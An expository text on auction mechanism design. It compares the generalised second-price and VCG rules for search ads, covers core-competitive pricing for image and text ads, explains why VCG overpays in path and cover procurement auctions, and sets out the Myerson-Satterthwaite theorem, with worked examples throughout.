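Search engines auction the advertising slots on their results pages separately for each search. The rule that came to dominate this market, the *generalised second-price auction* (GSP), closely resembles VCG but charges more for the same bids. GSP does not necessarily earn more, because it gives advertisers a reason to bid less.

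An advertiser chooses a search term and bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, which attracts the most clicks. The second-highest bidder gets the second slot, and so on. Under GSP, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click it receives. With only one slot, GSP and VCG are both the second-price auction.

The first such auctions charged advertisers their own bids. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how this worked at Overture, which started selling clicks in 1997. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, so each kept trying to outbid the next by a cent, and some used software to do it. Google introduced GSP in February 2002, and Overture later switched to it.

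### The same bids under both rules

In an example from Edelman and colleagues, the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The table shows what they would pay if they all bid their true values.

| Advertiser | Clicks | GSP payment | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values a click at 10 | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| Values a click at 4 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
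| Values a click at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 1,000 | 800 |

Without the first advertiser, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth 400 dollars to it. The third would get the second slot, worth 200 dollars to it. The first advertiser's VCG payment is the sum of these two amounts, 600 dollars.

A seller can charge VCG prices without forecasting the hourly number of clicks, which is hard to know in advance. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, show how to do this one click at a time. The seller charges the first advertiser 4 dollars for each click on the top slot, as under GSP. It then credits the advertiser 2 dollars, the gap between the second and third bids, for each click on the second slot. The bill is 800 − 200 = 600 dollars. Since the credit is never negative, VCG never charges more than GSP for the same bids.

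### Why advertisers bid less under GSP

In this example, truthful bidding happens to be an equilibrium under GSP. The first advertiser makes a profit of 1,200 in the top slot and would make only 800 in the second. But if the second slot got 199 clicks instead of 100, the first advertiser would still make 1,200 when everyone bids truthfully, and could make more by lowering its bid to 3. It would then drop to the second slot, pay 2 per click and make 8 × 199 = 1,592.

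To predict where bids will settle, Edelman and colleagues look for *locally envy-free* equilibria, in which no advertiser would rather have the slot above its own at the price that slot's occupant pays. They prove that the lowest-revenue equilibrium of this kind has the same payments as VCG.

At the lowest envy-free prices, each advertiser is just indifferent between its own slot and the one above. In the original example, the third advertiser must not envy the second slot, so that slot must cost at least 2 × 100 = 200. The top slot would bring the second advertiser 100 extra clicks worth 400, so it must cost at least 200 + 400 = 600 to prevent envy. These minimum prices equal the VCG payments, because under VCG each advertiser pays the value of the clicks that the others lose by its presence.

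The next table compares revenue in the two versions of the example, assuming that nobody bids above its value.

| | Second slot gets 100 clicks | Second slot gets 199 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| GSP with truthful bids | 1,000 | 1,198 |
| GSP in envy-free equilibria | 800 to 1,000 | 800 to 806 |
| VCG | 800 | 800 |

In the second version, GSP seems to earn almost 50% more than VCG if bids stay the same, but less than 1% more in any envy-free equilibrium. The advantage shrinks because a bid above 2.04 from the second advertiser would drive the first down to the second slot.

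Edelman and colleagues also study an ascending version of GSP in which advertisers don't know one another's values. Its only equilibrium in continuous strategies gives everyone the same profit as VCG, so revenue is again the same.

### Equilibria that earn much less, or more

Edelman and colleagues defend the assumption that bids settle without envy. They argue that an advertiser who envies the slot above can raise its own bid, making the rival in that slot pay more at no cost to itself. If the rival retaliates by bidding just below it, the two swap places and the envious advertiser gets the slot it wanted. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011) object in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* that the rival may have no reason to retaliate, and that the envious advertiser may prefer to keep prices low in the long run.

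Without this assumption, GSP can earn less than VCG. In the original example, suppose the advertisers bid 10, 2 and 0. The first pays 2 per click and the second pays nothing, so revenue is 400, half of what VCG earns. The third advertiser could take the second slot only by paying 2 per click, which is all a click is worth to it. Neither of the others can gain by changing its bid.

In *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction*, Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos (2012) show that the gap between GSP and VCG revenue can be arbitrarily large in either direction. In one of their examples, GSP revenue is zero and VCG revenue is positive. In another, GSP earns far more. Suppose two slots get 100 and 99 clicks, and two advertisers value a click at 100 dollars and 1 dollar. If both bid 1 dollar per click and the first advertiser gets the top slot, GSP raises 100 dollars. VCG with truthful bids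 raises only 1 dollar, the value of the one extra click that the second advertiser loses.

They also prove that if advertisers know one another's values and don't bid above their own, GSP earns at least half of what VCG collects from everyone except the advertiser with the highest value. This protects the seller when many advertisers make substantial payments, but not when one advertiser accounts for most of the revenue. If advertisers are uncertain about one another's values, GSP without a reserve price can again earn nothing while VCG earns a positive amount. When values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution, a suitable reserve price guarantees GSP at least a sixth of the highest possible expected revenue.

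These comparisons are somewhat unfair to GSP, because they set its worst equilibrium against truthful bidding under VCG. The zero-revenue example effectively has only one slot, so GSP and VCG are identical there and the same bids are an equilibrium under both. Dütting and colleagues show that VCG can also have equilibria with arbitrarily low revenue when advertisers don't bid truthfully. But GSP's bad equilibria are harder to dismiss, because an advertiser under VCG can safely bid its true value instead, while GSP generally offers no such safe bid.

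The limited evidence from practice gives some support to the envy-free prediction. Edelman and colleagues cite Hal Varian's analysis of Google's auction data, which found that envy-free equilibria described the basic features of prices reasonably accurately. Forecasts of revenue seem less reliable. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) reports simulations of first-price auctions and two versions of GSP, using seven models of advertisers' values. Revenue varied greatly with the auction rule, the model and the equilibrium that advertisers reached.

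### Why Google kept GSP for search

Google came close to switching. Varian and Harris, who both worked there, report that an engineer, Eric Veach, independently devised a truthful auction for clicks a few months after GSP started. Varian recognised it as VCG. Google seriously considered adopting it in the summer of 2002 but shelved the idea for three reasons:

- The GSP auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention.
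- VCG was harder to explain to advertisers.
- Advertisers would have had to raise their bids above the levels they were used to.

The third problem could have cost Google money even though the two rules have an equilibrium in common. Suppose the advertisers in the original example bid 10, 3 and 2 under GSP, which raises 800. If the seller switched to VCG and the bids didn't change, the first advertiser would pay 3 × 100 + 200 = 500 and the second would pay 200. Revenue would fall to 700 until the second advertiser raised its bid to 4. Edelman and colleagues also mention slow adjustment, and add that a seller can't be sure revenue will recover, because even strategically equivalent auctions have produced different results in experiments.

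By 2014, according to Varian and Harris, Facebook was using VCG for ads on its social network, while Google and Microsoft still used GSP for search. Google had also introduced a version of VCG in late 2012 for *contextual ads*, which it matches to the text of other companies' web pages. These ads had no single standard layout. A relevant ad sometimes attracted more clicks when it was enlarged and shown alone than when it appeared with three weaker ones. Google could use VCG to decide when to do this and how much to charge, which was difficult under GSP.

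Truthful bids also had practical advantages. An advertiser didn't need to guess which layout would appear, and it could use the same bid in outside auctions that charged the second-highest price. It could also bid its average value for a click when one bid covered many searches. Varian and Harris say the new system, which is close but not identical to VCG, seemed to be working well, though they give no revenue figures.

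They also say that most of the known problems with VCG did not matter in Google's situation. This claim is easy to accept when the slots are of equal size, because each advertiser can use only one. The slots are then substitutes, and VCG revenue equals the minimum core revenue. The claim is less obvious when one large ad can replace several small ones.

### Ads of different sizes

A large ad needs several lines of space together, so the lines are complements for its advertiser. Hartline, Immorlica and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Fast Core Pricing for Rich Advertising Auctions* (2016), using bids from 19,996 auctions on Bing. Advertisers had ads of various lengths, and each auction could show up to four ads. The table gives average revenue without reserve prices, as a multiple of VCG's revenue with 10 lines.

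| Lines available | VCG | GSP | Core prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.72 | 2.32 |
| 35 | 1.18 | 2.05 | 2.45 |

Core prices roughly double VCG revenue here, but would have added only about 3% in the FCC's assignment stage. With 20 lines, calculating core prices took about 54 milliseconds per auction, compared with 10 milliseconds for VCG. Hartline and colleagues consider the core-price calculation fast enough for a search engine.

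However, the simulation applies all three rules to bids that advertisers chose under Bing's existing auction. They had reason to bid below their values in that auction, so VCG would probably earn more once they adjusted. Hartline and colleagues describe the results as short-term effects. They expect core prices to encourage truthful bids over time, but the earlier results on core-selecting auctions show that advertisers may still gain by bidding less than their values.

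### One image against several text ads

Suppose a space can hold either one image or four text ads. Four text advertisers each value a place at 10, and an image advertiser values the whole space at 20. VCG chooses the text ads. If any one of them dropped out, the other three would still outbid the image by 30 to 20, so all four pay nothing, as in the two-licence auction, whereas the minimum revenue in the core is 20.

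The truthful auctions in *Core-competitive Auctions* guarantee the seller a share of the core minimum. They first compare the image's bid with the most the seller could raise by charging every winning text ad the same price. Here, four text ads at 10 each could bring in 40, so the text ads win. Each pays 5, because it would lose its place if it bid less, and revenue equals the core minimum of 20.

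This simple rule works less well when the text ads have unequal values. Suppose they bid 12, 6, 4 and 3. Selling one place at 12, two at 6, three at 4 or four at 3 would each bring in 12, so an image with a bid of 26 would win and pay only 12. The core minimum is 25, because the text ads together bid that much for the space.

The paper's deterministic auction corrects for this by multiplying the text ads' figure by √(ln k), where k is the number of text ads that fit. With four places, the factor is about 1.18, so the image now pays 14.1. But when the text ads win, they no longer have to match the image's full bid, so in the first example they would pay 17 in total instead of 20. The factor balances the revenue lost in the two cases, and the guaranteed share of the core minimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln k).

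The randomised auction has a better guarantee for large k:

1. If the image's bid is at most twice the text ads' figure, text ads win and together pay at least half the image's bid.
2. If it is higher, the image wins with a probability that rises with its bid and eventually reaches 1. Otherwise the space stays empty.

Randomising the auction improves the revenue guarantee only slightly at realistic sizes. With 100 text ads, the randomised auction is proven to raise at least about 46% of the minimum core revenue, compared with 41% for the deterministic auction. With four text ads, the deterministic auction has the higher guarantee, at 57% compared with 50%.

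The randomised guarantee is the best possible, up to a constant factor. The proof draws the bidders' values at random so that any price earns, on average, at most 1/k from each text ad and at most 1 from the image ad. Expected revenue is then at most 2, while the expected core minimum grows like ln(ln k). The corresponding limit for deterministic auctions assumes that the auction treats identical text ads alike and that a losing ad can't hurt a winner by lowering its bid.

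These auctions give up some efficiency to protect revenue. If the text ads bid 12, 6, 4 and 3 and the image bids 16, the image wins under the deterministic rule, even though the text ads are worth 25 in total. Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. *Core-competitive Auctions* proves that an auction that sells only to VCG winners, as Micali and Valiant's does, can't guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than 1/ln k.

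*Design and Analysis of Auction Mechanisms* (Tsikiridis, 2023) extends the approach to any sale in which each bidder either wins or loses. Its truthful auction uses no randomness and guarantees a share of the core minimum that shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, where n is the number of bidders. The earlier auctions still have the stronger guarantee for a space shared by text and image ads.

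## Buying a route through a network: why VCG can overpay

A buyer who uses VCG may pay far too much. The standard example is a *path auction*. A company wants to send data between two points in a network, and a different firm owns each link. Only the owner knows what it would cost to carry the data. Under VCG, every owner reports its cost, and the company buys the cheapest route and pays the owners along it.

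Let d be the cost of the cheapest route, and let d₋ₑ be the cost of the cheapest route that avoids link e. Karger and Nikolova, in *On the Expected Overpayment of VCG Mechanisms in Large Networks*, write the VCG payment for a link on the cheapest route as

payment for e = cost of e + (d₋ₑ − d)

The term in brackets is the owner's marginal contribution, which it keeps as profit. Owners of links off the route receive nothing.

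### Ten links, ten full payments

Suppose the cheapest route has ten links that each cost 0, and the only other route shares no links with it and costs 1. If any one of the ten links were removed, the buyer would have to use the other route, so d₋ₑ is 1 and d is 0. Each of the ten owners therefore receives 1, and the buyer pays 10. With k free links and a separate route costing L, the buyer pays kL.

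If a single firm owned all ten links, VCG would pay it only 1. The links are complements, because the buyer needs all ten to avoid the detour, but the formula credits each owner with the whole saving. The ten owners correspond to bidders 2 and 3 in the two-licence auction, and the separate route corresponds to bidder 1. *First-Price Path Auctions* points out that buying from one supplier involves one bonus, whereas buying a route requires a bonus for every owner on it. Conitzer and Sandholm's suppliers of one item each exploit the same effect.

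The outcome is also outside the core, because the owners of the separate route could offer to carry the data for 5, and both they and the buyer would be better off. In any core outcome, the ten owners would receive at most 1 in total.

A firm that owned the whole route could raise the payment it received from 1 to 10 by posing as ten firms. *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (Kempe, Salek and Moore, 2009) cites a proof by Du, Sami and Shi that path auctions, like package auctions, can't be both efficient and safe from bidding under false names.

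The buyer's total payment depends on the layout of the network as well as the length of the route. Suppose each of the ten free links has its own bypass costing 0.1. Together, the bypasses form a separate route that still costs 1. But losing one link now adds only 0.1 to the buyer's cost, so each owner receives 0.1 and the buyer pays 1 in total.

At the other extreme, every possible route may use the same link, such as the only bridge across a river. VCG then sets no limit on what the link's owner receives, so most of the theory assumes that no link is a monopoly. A buyer can limit each payment by naming a fallback, such as sending the data some other way for 5, but the total can still exceed the price of the fallback. If the only route consisted of ten links that cost their owners nothing, the buyer would pay 5 for each link, for a total of 50.

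### Other truthful rules overpay too

VCG can overpay even when the links aren't free. Suppose the cheapest route has ten links and costs 100, and a separate route costs 110. Each owner on the cheapest route receives its cost plus 10, so the buyer pays 200. In general, if the cheapest route has k links and costs L, and the separate route costs L(1 + ε), the buyer pays L(1 + kε).

To pay less than VCG, another truthful mechanism would have to buy different routes. Once the rule for choosing a route is fixed, truthfulness requires the buyer to pay each winning owner its threshold, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. Losing owners receive nothing. A buyer who wants to pay fewer bonuses might therefore favour routes with fewer links.

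Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos studied this idea in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002). They defined a *min function mechanism*, which gives each route a score that rises with the bids of its links and buys the route with the lowest score. VCG is the case where the score is the sum of the bids. Multiplying that sum by a factor that grows with the number of links would favour routes with fewer links.

They found that every such mechanism can overpay as badly as VCG. Archer (2004), in *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents*, states the result exactly. It applies to networks that contain either a direct link between the two end points or three routes that share no intermediate points. On these networks, a truthful mechanism can be forced to pay L(1 + kε), even if there is a separate route costing L(1 + ε), provided that it meets four conditions:

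- A route wins if all its owners bid low enough.
- An owner can make its link lose by bidding high enough, as long as another route is available.
- A winning route still wins if links outside it become more expensive.
- If two routes are tied, a small change in a relevant bid breaks the tie.

The third condition does most of the work in the proof, and a truthful mechanism can violate it. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, removed all four conditions. They showed that with two separate routes of n₁ and n₂ links, any truthful mechanism with voluntary participation can be forced to pay at least

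L + (extra cost of the other route) × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose there are two routes, P and Q, with ten links each, and every link costs 10.

1. Raise the cost of one link on each route by 10. There are 100 ways to choose the two links, and in each case one of the two raised links is on the losing route.
2. There are only 20 links, so some link must be on the losing route in at least five of these cases. Say it is link q on route Q.
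3. When q costs 20, route P therefore wins even if any one of five particular links on P also costs 20.
4. Now let q cost 20 and every other link cost 10. Route P wins, at a cost of 100 against 110. Five of its owners could each have reported 20 and still won, so the buyer must pay them 20 each. It must pay the other five at least 10 each, for a total of at least 150.

VCG would pay 200 in this case. The bound is therefore half as strong as Archer and Tardos's, but it covers every truthful mechanism, including those that choose at random among truthful rules.

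### Overpayment compared with what?

The *frugality ratio* of a mechanism is the largest possible ratio of its total payment to some benchmark. The benchmark can't be the actual cost of the cheapest route, because even if just two suppliers with costs of 1 and 100 competed for one contract, the second price of 100 would look a hundred times too high.

Early work compared VCG's payment with the cost of the cheapest route that shares no link with the winning one. By that standard, VCG has a frugality ratio of n when the winning route has n links. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* points out that such a route may not exist, even when no link is a monopoly. A small network in *Beyond VCG*, by Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, has this problem. Suppose a buyer wants to get from A to D, and all links are one-way. The links A–B, B–C and C–D are free, while A–C and B–D cost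 1 each. The cheapest route is A–B–C–D. No link is a monopoly, but every other route shares a link with the cheapest one, so the benchmark does not exist.

VCG works normally here. Avoiding any one of the three free links would cost 1, so the buyer pays 3.

Karlin and colleagues instead ask what the buyer would pay in a first-price auction if the owners knew one another's costs. In the example with ten free links, the owners would raise their bids until the total reached 1. In general, the winners' bids must meet three conditions:

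- No winner bids below its cost.
- The cheapest set of links remains the cheapest at these bids, assuming that losing owners bid their costs.
- No winner can raise its bid without losing.

Their benchmark is the lowest total that meets these conditions. It is modelled on an equilibrium but isn't defined as one, because a first-price auction may have no exact equilibrium when bids tie. In the A-to-D network, the bids for A–B and B–C can add up to at most 1, because A–C could replace them. The same limit applies to B–C and C–D. The lowest total is 1, when the owner of B–C bids 1 and the other two bid 0. The highest is 2, when the owners of A–B and C–D each bid 1.

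| Benchmark for the A-to-D network | Amount | VCG payment as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of the cheapest route | 0 | Infinite |
| Cheapest separate route | Does not exist | Undefined |
| Lowest first-price total | 1 | 3 |
| Highest first-price total | 2 | 1.5 |

Kempe and colleagues prefer the highest total. The lowest total can rise when the buyer gains an option or a losing link becomes cheaper, which is odd for a measure of competitive cost. It is also NP-hard to compute for path auctions. The highest total avoids these problems and equals the core maximum from the first section, since the first two conditions are those for a core outcome. It is the better choice for judging whether VCG payments exceed what competition would justify. The lowest total is a stricter test for a buyer who hopes to bargain well.

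### The square-root mechanism

When the two routes have different numbers of links, a truthful mechanism can have a much lower frugality ratio than VCG. The *square-root mechanism* of Karlin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Find the two routes with the lowest combined cost that have no link in common, and ignore all other links.
2. If these routes meet at intermediate points, divide them into sections at those points.
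3. In each section, multiply each side's total cost by the square root of its number of links, and buy the side with the lower result.
4. Pay each winning owner its threshold.

Suppose one route has ten links and the other has one. The mechanism multiplies the cost of the ten-link route by √10, or about 3.16. The table compares its payments with VCG's.

| Cost of the ten-link route | Cost of the single link | VCG buys | VCG pays | Square-root mechanism buys | Square-root mechanism pays |
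|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ten links | 10 | Ten links | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0 | Single link | 1 | Single link | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Ten links | 5.5 | Single link | 1.58 |

In the first row, each of the ten owners could ask for up to 1/√10 before its route lost, so the ten payments add up to √10. The drawback appears in the second row, where the single link faces weaker competition and its owner receives more than under VCG. The multiplier makes the worst case the same for both routes, at 3.16 times the benchmark, compared with 10 times under VCG.

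For two separate routes with s₁ and s₂ links, the frugality ratio is √(s₁s₂) for the square-root mechanism and the larger of s₁ and s₂ for VCG. If one route has 100 links and the other has one, the ratios are 10 and 100. If the routes have equal numbers of links, the multipliers cancel and the two mechanisms are identical.

In the third row, the mechanism is inefficient because it buys a link costing 1 when the other route costs only 0.5. Discarding links in the first step can also cause inefficiency. In the A-to-D network, A–B–D and A–C–D are the only two routes that share no link, so the mechanism ignores B–C. The remaining routes cost 1 each, and the buyer pays 1 for whichever one it chooses. VCG would have paid 3 for a route that cost its owners nothing. The buyer saves 2, but the owners bear an unnecessary cost of 1.

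Karlin and colleagues proved that on any network without a monopoly, the square-root mechanism's ratio is at most 2√2 times the lowest ratio any truthful mechanism could achieve. Chen, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques*, reduced that factor to 2 and showed that the mechanism is optimal if the benchmark is the highest first-price total. Their proof needs a technical condition on how payments vary with bids, which any practical mechanism would meet. For two separate routes, no truthful mechanism that meets this condition can have a ratio below √(s₁s₂) under either benchmark. With ten links on each route, the minimum is therefore 10, which VCG already achieves.

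### When VCG does not overpay

VCG pays no more than the benchmark when every winning supplier competes with its own replacement. This condition holds when the buyer is purchasing a *spanning tree*, the smallest set of links that connects every point in a network.

Suppose four towns lie on a ring. Three of the links cost 1 each and the fourth costs 5. A buyer who wants to connect all four towns needs any three links, so it buys the three cheap ones. If one of them were missing, the buyer would replace it with the link that costs 5. VCG therefore pays 5 to each of the three owners, or 15 in total. In a first-price auction, each owner could also bid up to 5, so the benchmark is 15 and the ratio is 1.

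Now suppose the buyer only wants a route between the two towns at the ends of the expensive link. The cheapest route uses the same three cheap links and costs 3, but the expensive link can now replace all three at once. VCG pays each cheap link's owner 1 + (5 − 3) = 3, or 9 in total, while first-price bids could total only 5.

| What the buyer wants | Actual cost | VCG payment | Benchmark | Ratio |
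|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree connecting all four towns | 3 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| A route between two neighbouring towns | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

The buyer pays more for the tree, and pays five times what it costs the suppliers. A ratio of 1 means only that the payment rule adds nothing to the price competition would set, so the purchase can still be expensive.

Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG has a frugality ratio of 1 if and only if no supplier is a monopoly and the sets that meet the buyer's needs are the bases of a matroid. The matroid condition requires that, for any two of these sets, the members found only in the first can be paired with those found only in the second so that swapping any one of them for its partner gives another set that meets the buyer's needs. Under these conditions, each winner in a first-price auction bids up to the cost of a suitable replacement, and VCG pays no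 more than that.

If the condition fails, VCG overpays at some link costs. The simplest case is a ten-link route competing with a single link. The single link is the replacement for all ten links, so VCG counts it in each of the ten owners' payments.

Talwar had answered the same question in *The Price of Truth* (2003), using the cheapest separate solution as the benchmark. By that standard, VCG never overpays if and only if the sets form a *frugoid*, a wider class that includes every matroid, so which purchases count as safe depends on the benchmark. Both results fit the earlier pattern in selling, where substitutes protect revenue. Garg, Kumar and colleagues show in *Coalitional games on graphs* that the mechanism is frugal exactly when the suppliers are substitutes.

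### Covers, several routes and cuts

Chen et al. and Kempe et al. independently extended the square-root idea to harder purchases. Both start with the *vertex cover* problem, in which a different firm owns each node of a network and the buyer needs a set of nodes that touches every link. For example, a company that wants to monitor all the traffic in a network needs to place equipment on such a set.

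Chen and colleagues' version of the mechanism gives each node a weight, such that the weights of its neighbours add up to α times its own, where α is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. The weights form the matching eigenvector. The mechanism divides each bid by the node's weight, buys the cover with the lowest total and pays each winner its threshold.

Suppose a hub is connected to nine outer nodes, which are not connected to one another. The buyer needs either the hub or all nine outer nodes. Here α is 3, the hub has a weight of 3 and each outer node has a weight of 1, since 9 × 1 = 3 × 3. If the hub costs 1 and the outer nodes cost nothing, VCG pays the owner of each outer node 1, or 9 in total. The weighted mechanism pays each of them 1/3, or 3 in total.

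These weights make the total payment the same in each of the worst cases. Suppose node v has a cost of 1 and every other node has a cost of 0. The mechanism buys v's neighbours and pays each one its weight divided by v's weight. By the definition of the weights, these payments add up to α, whichever node v is. Chen and colleagues prove that the frugality ratio is at most α for any costs. An earlier mechanism, from *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, guaranteed only that the ratio is at most twice the largest number of neighbours of any node, which is 18 in this example.

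The same method works for buying k routes that share no links. The mechanism keeps only the k + 1 separate routes with the lowest combined cost. It then treats two links as neighbours if removing both would leave fewer than k separate routes, and runs the vertex cover mechanism on the links.

| Purchase | How close the mechanism's frugality ratio is to the best possible |
|---|---|
| Vertex cover, Chen and colleagues | Optimal if no three nodes are all linked to one another |
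| Vertex cover, Kempe and colleagues | Optimal for every network, but can take too long to compute |
| k separate routes | Optimal against the highest first-price total, and within a factor of k + 1 against the lowest |
| A cut, meaning links that block every route between two points | Within a factor of 2 against the highest first-price total |

Even an optimal mechanism can pay much more than the benchmark. If a buyer needs two of three separate routes, each with ten links, Chen and colleagues' lower bound implies that any truthful mechanism sometimes pays at least ten times the benchmark. For example, if every link is free except one that costs 1, VCG buys the two routes without that link and pays 20, while the benchmark is 2.

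The procurement auction in *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) never pays more than twice the cost of the second-best solution, as long as each bidder has a possible allocation in which it is not the only winner. Under Elkind and colleagues' bound, no truthful path auction with voluntary participation can guarantee this limit for two routes of ten links each, where payments can approach five times the cost of the second-best route.

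### Typical costs

All these ratios describe the worst possible costs. Elkind and colleagues also studied the average case, where the buyer knows how likely different costs are. Suppose there are two separate routes with 100 links each, and each link's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each route costs about 50, and the gap between them averages about 3.3. VCG pays each of the 100 winning links its cost plus this gap, so the buyer pays about 374 on average for a route that costs its owners about 48.

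The buyer can avoid most of this overpayment by refusing to pay more than 1 for any link, since it knows that no link costs more than that. The total is then at most 100. The limit doesn't affect efficiency, because every owner is still willing to take part. This is the buying version of Krishna and Perry's reluctant-type rule.

For these costs, Elkind and colleagues show that VCG with the limit has the lowest expected payment of any mechanism, even under the weaker Bayesian requirement. In general, if costs are independent, the best mechanism uses the buyer's counterpart of Myerson's virtual value. It replaces each link's cost c with the *virtual cost*

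c + F(c)/f(c)

where F and f now describe the distribution of the link's cost. If virtual costs rise with costs, the best mechanism buys the route with the lowest total virtual cost and pays each owner its threshold. It is truthful in the strong sense, so the worst-case bounds still apply to it.

The advantage over VCG can be large when costs have no upper limit. If costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the virtual cost is eᶜ + c − 1, so a link that costs 1 counts as 2.7 and one that costs 5 counts as 152. An owner that tried to claim the whole cost difference between two long routes would therefore make its own route lose. With n links on each of two routes, the average overpayment per link grows only like log n, compared with √n under VCG. Elkind and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 links per route showed the same pattern.

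A buyer can also lower its expected VCG payments by removing some links before the auction. *True Costs of Cheap Labor Are Hard To Measure* shows that this can reduce the total by a factor proportional to the size of the network. Suppose a route of ten free links competes with two direct links that cost 1 each. VCG pays 10 for the ten-link route. If the buyer excludes that route, the two direct links compete with each other and the buyer pays 1. However, finding the best set of links to remove is NP-hard, and excluding a free route is inefficient.

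### Overpayment in real networks

Real networks usually have many short detours, so they resemble the example with ten separate bypasses more than the one with two long routes. Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated VCG payments for a map of the Internet with 5,773 nodes, each representing a network run by a company or other organisation. They assumed that each node on a route had a cost of 1. Archer reports that 68% of the payments were 1, which means no bonus, and 28% were 2. The average was 1.44, so VCG paid 44% more than the cost. These figures imply that the remaining 4% of payments averaged about 5.

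Archer thinks 44% is probably too low. When every node costs the same, many pairs of points have two equally cheap routes, and a node earns no bonus if a detour around it adds no cost. If costs varied even slightly, those bonuses would become positive. He suggested repeating the experiment with varied costs, which would also show whether favouring routes with fewer nodes could save money.

Later work on random networks suggests that overpayment would remain moderate. Milena Mihail, Christos Papadimitriou and Amin Saberi proved that the expected overpayment in a sparse random network is at most a small constant factor. In simulated networks where new nodes tend to connect to those that already have many links, as on the Internet, the overpayment is small when all costs are equal and shrinks as the network grows. When costs are uniformly random, it stays roughly constant instead of rising with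 the length of the route.

A buyer should therefore check what alternative routes exist before choosing a mechanism. VCG may add only a modest premium in a dense data network. It is much riskier when the only options are two long routes that share no links, because it then pays every owner on the cheaper route a premium equal to the full difference in cost between the two.

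## One buyer and one seller: why efficient trade needs a subsidy

In most of the cases so far, the party collecting or paying the money had no private information. In a trade between a buyer and a seller, both have private information, and VCG gives each a profit equal to its marginal contribution. These profits add up to more than the trade is worth.

Suppose a seller's cost of giving up an item is 4 and a buyer values the item at 10. Trade creates a gain of 6, and it requires both traders, so each one's marginal contribution is the full 6. VCG charges the buyer 4, the lowest bid that would still have won the item, and pays the seller 10, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold. Someone else has to cover the difference of 6. In general, if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c, the buyer pays c, the seller receives v, and the deficit v − c equals the whole gain from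 trade.

If v and c are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, trade is efficient half the time, and the average gain when it is efficient is 1/3. The expected gain and the expected deficit are therefore both 1/6.

The traders could instead split the difference between their reports and trade at a price of 7 in the example. This balances the budget but gives them a reason to misreport. If the seller reports 4, the buyer can report 5 and pay only 4.50.

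### Vickrey's marketing agency

Vickrey described this deficit in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, before he turned to auctions. He imagined a public agency that handles all trade in some commodity. Buyers and sellers report how much they would trade at each price, and the agency finds the price that balances supply and demand. For a supplier's rth unit, it pays the price that would have balanced the market if that supplier had offered only r units. It charges buyers in the same way.

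Suppose four buyers want one unit each, at values of 10, 8, 6 and 2, and four sellers have one unit each, at costs of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Three trades are efficient, for a total gain of 24 − 9 = 15. Each successful buyer pays 5, because without it the seller with a cost of 5 would keep its unit. Each successful seller receives 6, because without it the buyer with a value of 6 would go without. The agency collects 15 and pays out 18, leaving a deficit of 3. (As an earlier section showed, colluding traders can make the deficit of an exchange as large as they like.)

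Vickrey called the deficit the scheme's "basic drawback". Raising public money is costly, and he thought it "highly doubtful" that the benefits could justify running the scheme in full. He also objected that larger firms would get better prices, which would encourage mergers. If the sellers with costs of 1 and 3 merged, they would receive 13 instead of 12, because the price would have been 7 if the merged firm had offered only one unit. In the two-licence auction, VCG discouraged mergers because the two small bidders helped each other win. These sellers compete with each other, so VCG encourages them to merge.

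Vickrey did not find cheaper versions promising either, because they seemed to require outside information about the right price or to give traders a reason to misreport.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Vickrey's scheme is truthful in the strong sense. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that the weaker Bayesian requirement does not remove the need for a subsidy. Their theorem assumes that

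- the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each trader knows only its own;
- each comes from an interval, with a continuous and positive probability density throughout;
- the two intervals overlap; and
- both traders are risk neutral and care about money in the same way however much they have.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism can satisfy the Bayesian requirement, offer voluntary participation, always produce efficient trade and do without an outside subsidy. The theorem covers every form of bargaining, including haggling. If some bargaining procedure met the last three conditions, the traders could instead report their values to a mechanism that carried out the strategies they would have used, and that mechanism would meet all four.

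The theorem follows from the size of the VCG deficit. As Krishna and Perry showed, no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation collects more on average than the version of VCG that compares each participant with its most reluctant type. Here, those types are a buyer with the lowest possible value, L, and a seller with the highest possible cost, H. When trade takes place,

- the buyer pays c or L, whichever is higher; and
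- the seller receives v or H, whichever is lower.

The deficit is the distance between these two amounts. A price t lies between them if it is between L and H and also between c and v. Let F(t) be the probability that the seller's cost is at most t, and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is at most t. Adding up over all prices gives

expected deficit = ∫ F(t) (1 − G(t)) dt, from L to H

This is positive whenever the intervals overlap, so every efficient mechanism with voluntary participation needs a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite derived the same formula directly, as the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. In the uniform case, the formula gives the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

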